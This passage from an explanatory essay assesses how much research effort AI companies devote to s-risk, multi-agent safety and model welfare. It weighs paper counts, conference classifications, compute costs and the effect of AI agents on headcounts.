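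Model welfare is probably the closest that AI companies come to s-risk research. Anthropic wants its researchers to find low-cost ways to reduce the risk of harming its models, and one outcome that s-risk researchers fear is a future with vast numbers of suffering AI systems. Anthropic's welfare team would count toward both s-risk and digital-minds research if s-risk research is defined broadly. With a narrow definition, the companies add nothing to the s-risk total.

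### Counting papers instead

Since companies don't publish budgets by topic, some researchers have counted publications instead. Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked for papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites and searched the titles in a large preprint archive for certain terms. They included a paper if one of the companies had published it on its site or employed its first author. They found 80 papers and assigned each to one category. Of these, 31 were on training with human feedback, 19 were on interpretability, and none were on multi-agent safety.

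The zero is misleading, as Delaney and colleagues explain. They knew of relevant DeepMind papers that their search had missed because the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website didn't link to the paper, or the title, such as "Melting Pot 2.0", contained none of the search terms.

The same thing happened in a much bigger category. In the comments on a post about the study, a researcher on DeepMind's interpretability team estimated that the study had missed about half of the team's papers. The study also excluded DeepMind's blog posts but counted similar updates from Anthropic, because Anthropic calls them papers. Oscar Delaney accepted the limitation but did not add the missing papers, because adding them for only one company would have made the comparison inconsistent. Stein-Perlman (2024, *IAPS*), who wrote the post, called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality.

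Delaney and colleagues tried to allow for unpublished work by asking what companies gain from each kind of research. Multi-agent safety did poorly on two of their three tests, reputation and regulation. When several companies' agents cause an accident together, blame is hard to assign, so no company has much of its reputation at stake and regulators have trouble writing rules. The topic did better on the third test, usefulness, because customers want agents that work well with others. They expected it to progress slowly without outside money. This is a better argument for funding the field than the count of zero, because it doesn't depend on the search terms.

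Later counts have covered more papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found 255 papers on safety and reliability among 1,272 company papers on generative AI, or 20%. This percentage doesn't measure how much of the companies' research money goes to safety, because companies keep most of their work on improving language models secret. If a company published only its safety research, its percentage would be 100%, however little safety research it did.

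Lennart Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* had similar problems. It used an AI model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by their titles. The share of safety research appeared to fall steadily at Anthropic and rise at OpenAI, but a reader noticed that the analysis had left out Anthropic's separate alignment research blog, where Anthropic publishes many of its safety results. A count with the same gap would also have missed the study by Cassel and colleagues, which came out on that blog.

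Counts of conference papers avoid the differences between company websites but are worse at finding the smallest field. An automated classification of 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026 identified 2,328 on AI safety, of which 45 were about multi-agent safety and two about AI welfare. If papers were proportional to staff, McAleese's 620 technical FTEs would include

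620 × 45 ÷ 2,328 ≈ 12 people on multi-agent safety

620 × 2 ÷ 2,328 ≈ 0.5 people on AI welfare

The first number is reasonable, since the *Shallow Review* suggests 10 to 25. The second is too low, because Fish alone would exceed it. Welfare researchers often publish in philosophy journals, system cards and blog posts. Including more conferences helps only a little. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten venues, but only 2.5% of them come from venues on ethics and society.

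The conference counts also depend heavily on the rule for assigning papers to companies. DeepMind staff helped write 107 of the safety papers but led only 42. A university-led project with one DeepMind co-author may have taken very little of the company's time, so the count of 107 probably overstates DeepMind's effort and the count of 42 understates it.

### Computing power and AI agents

Even an accurate headcount would leave out computing power, a growing part of the cost. Anthropic gives its research fellows a stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, and roughly $15,000 a month for computing power. A philosopher writing about moral status and a fellow running experiments on Claude each count as one FTE, but the fellow also uses about $180,000 of computing power over a full year.

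Permanent staff may use more computing power than fellows do, and companies don't publish how much each team gets. If five welfare researchers each used $180,000 of it a year, the total would be $0.9 million. The assumed $600,000 per person may already cover some of this, because the overhead factor includes a little computing power.

AI agents make headcounts even less informative. They can write code, run experiments and analyze the results, so a team counted as five FTEs might do work that once took fifteen people. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 policy statement that AI systems were already automating AI research and development, but it is hard to say how much labor they replace. Early in 2026, Anthropic judged that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. The evaluation group METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that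 Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had scored too well on most of the company's tests for them to be useful.

Agents will increase some safety researchers' output more than others', which could change the three small fields' share of the total. Agents can easily run a thousand trials of how models divide a shared resource, but may be less help in deciding whether a model's distress matters morally. Company researchers can also use new models before their release and may have far more computing power than a charity. The Center for Reducing Suffering, for example, has a yearly budget of about $125,000, which is less than one Anthropic fellow's computing allowance for a full year.
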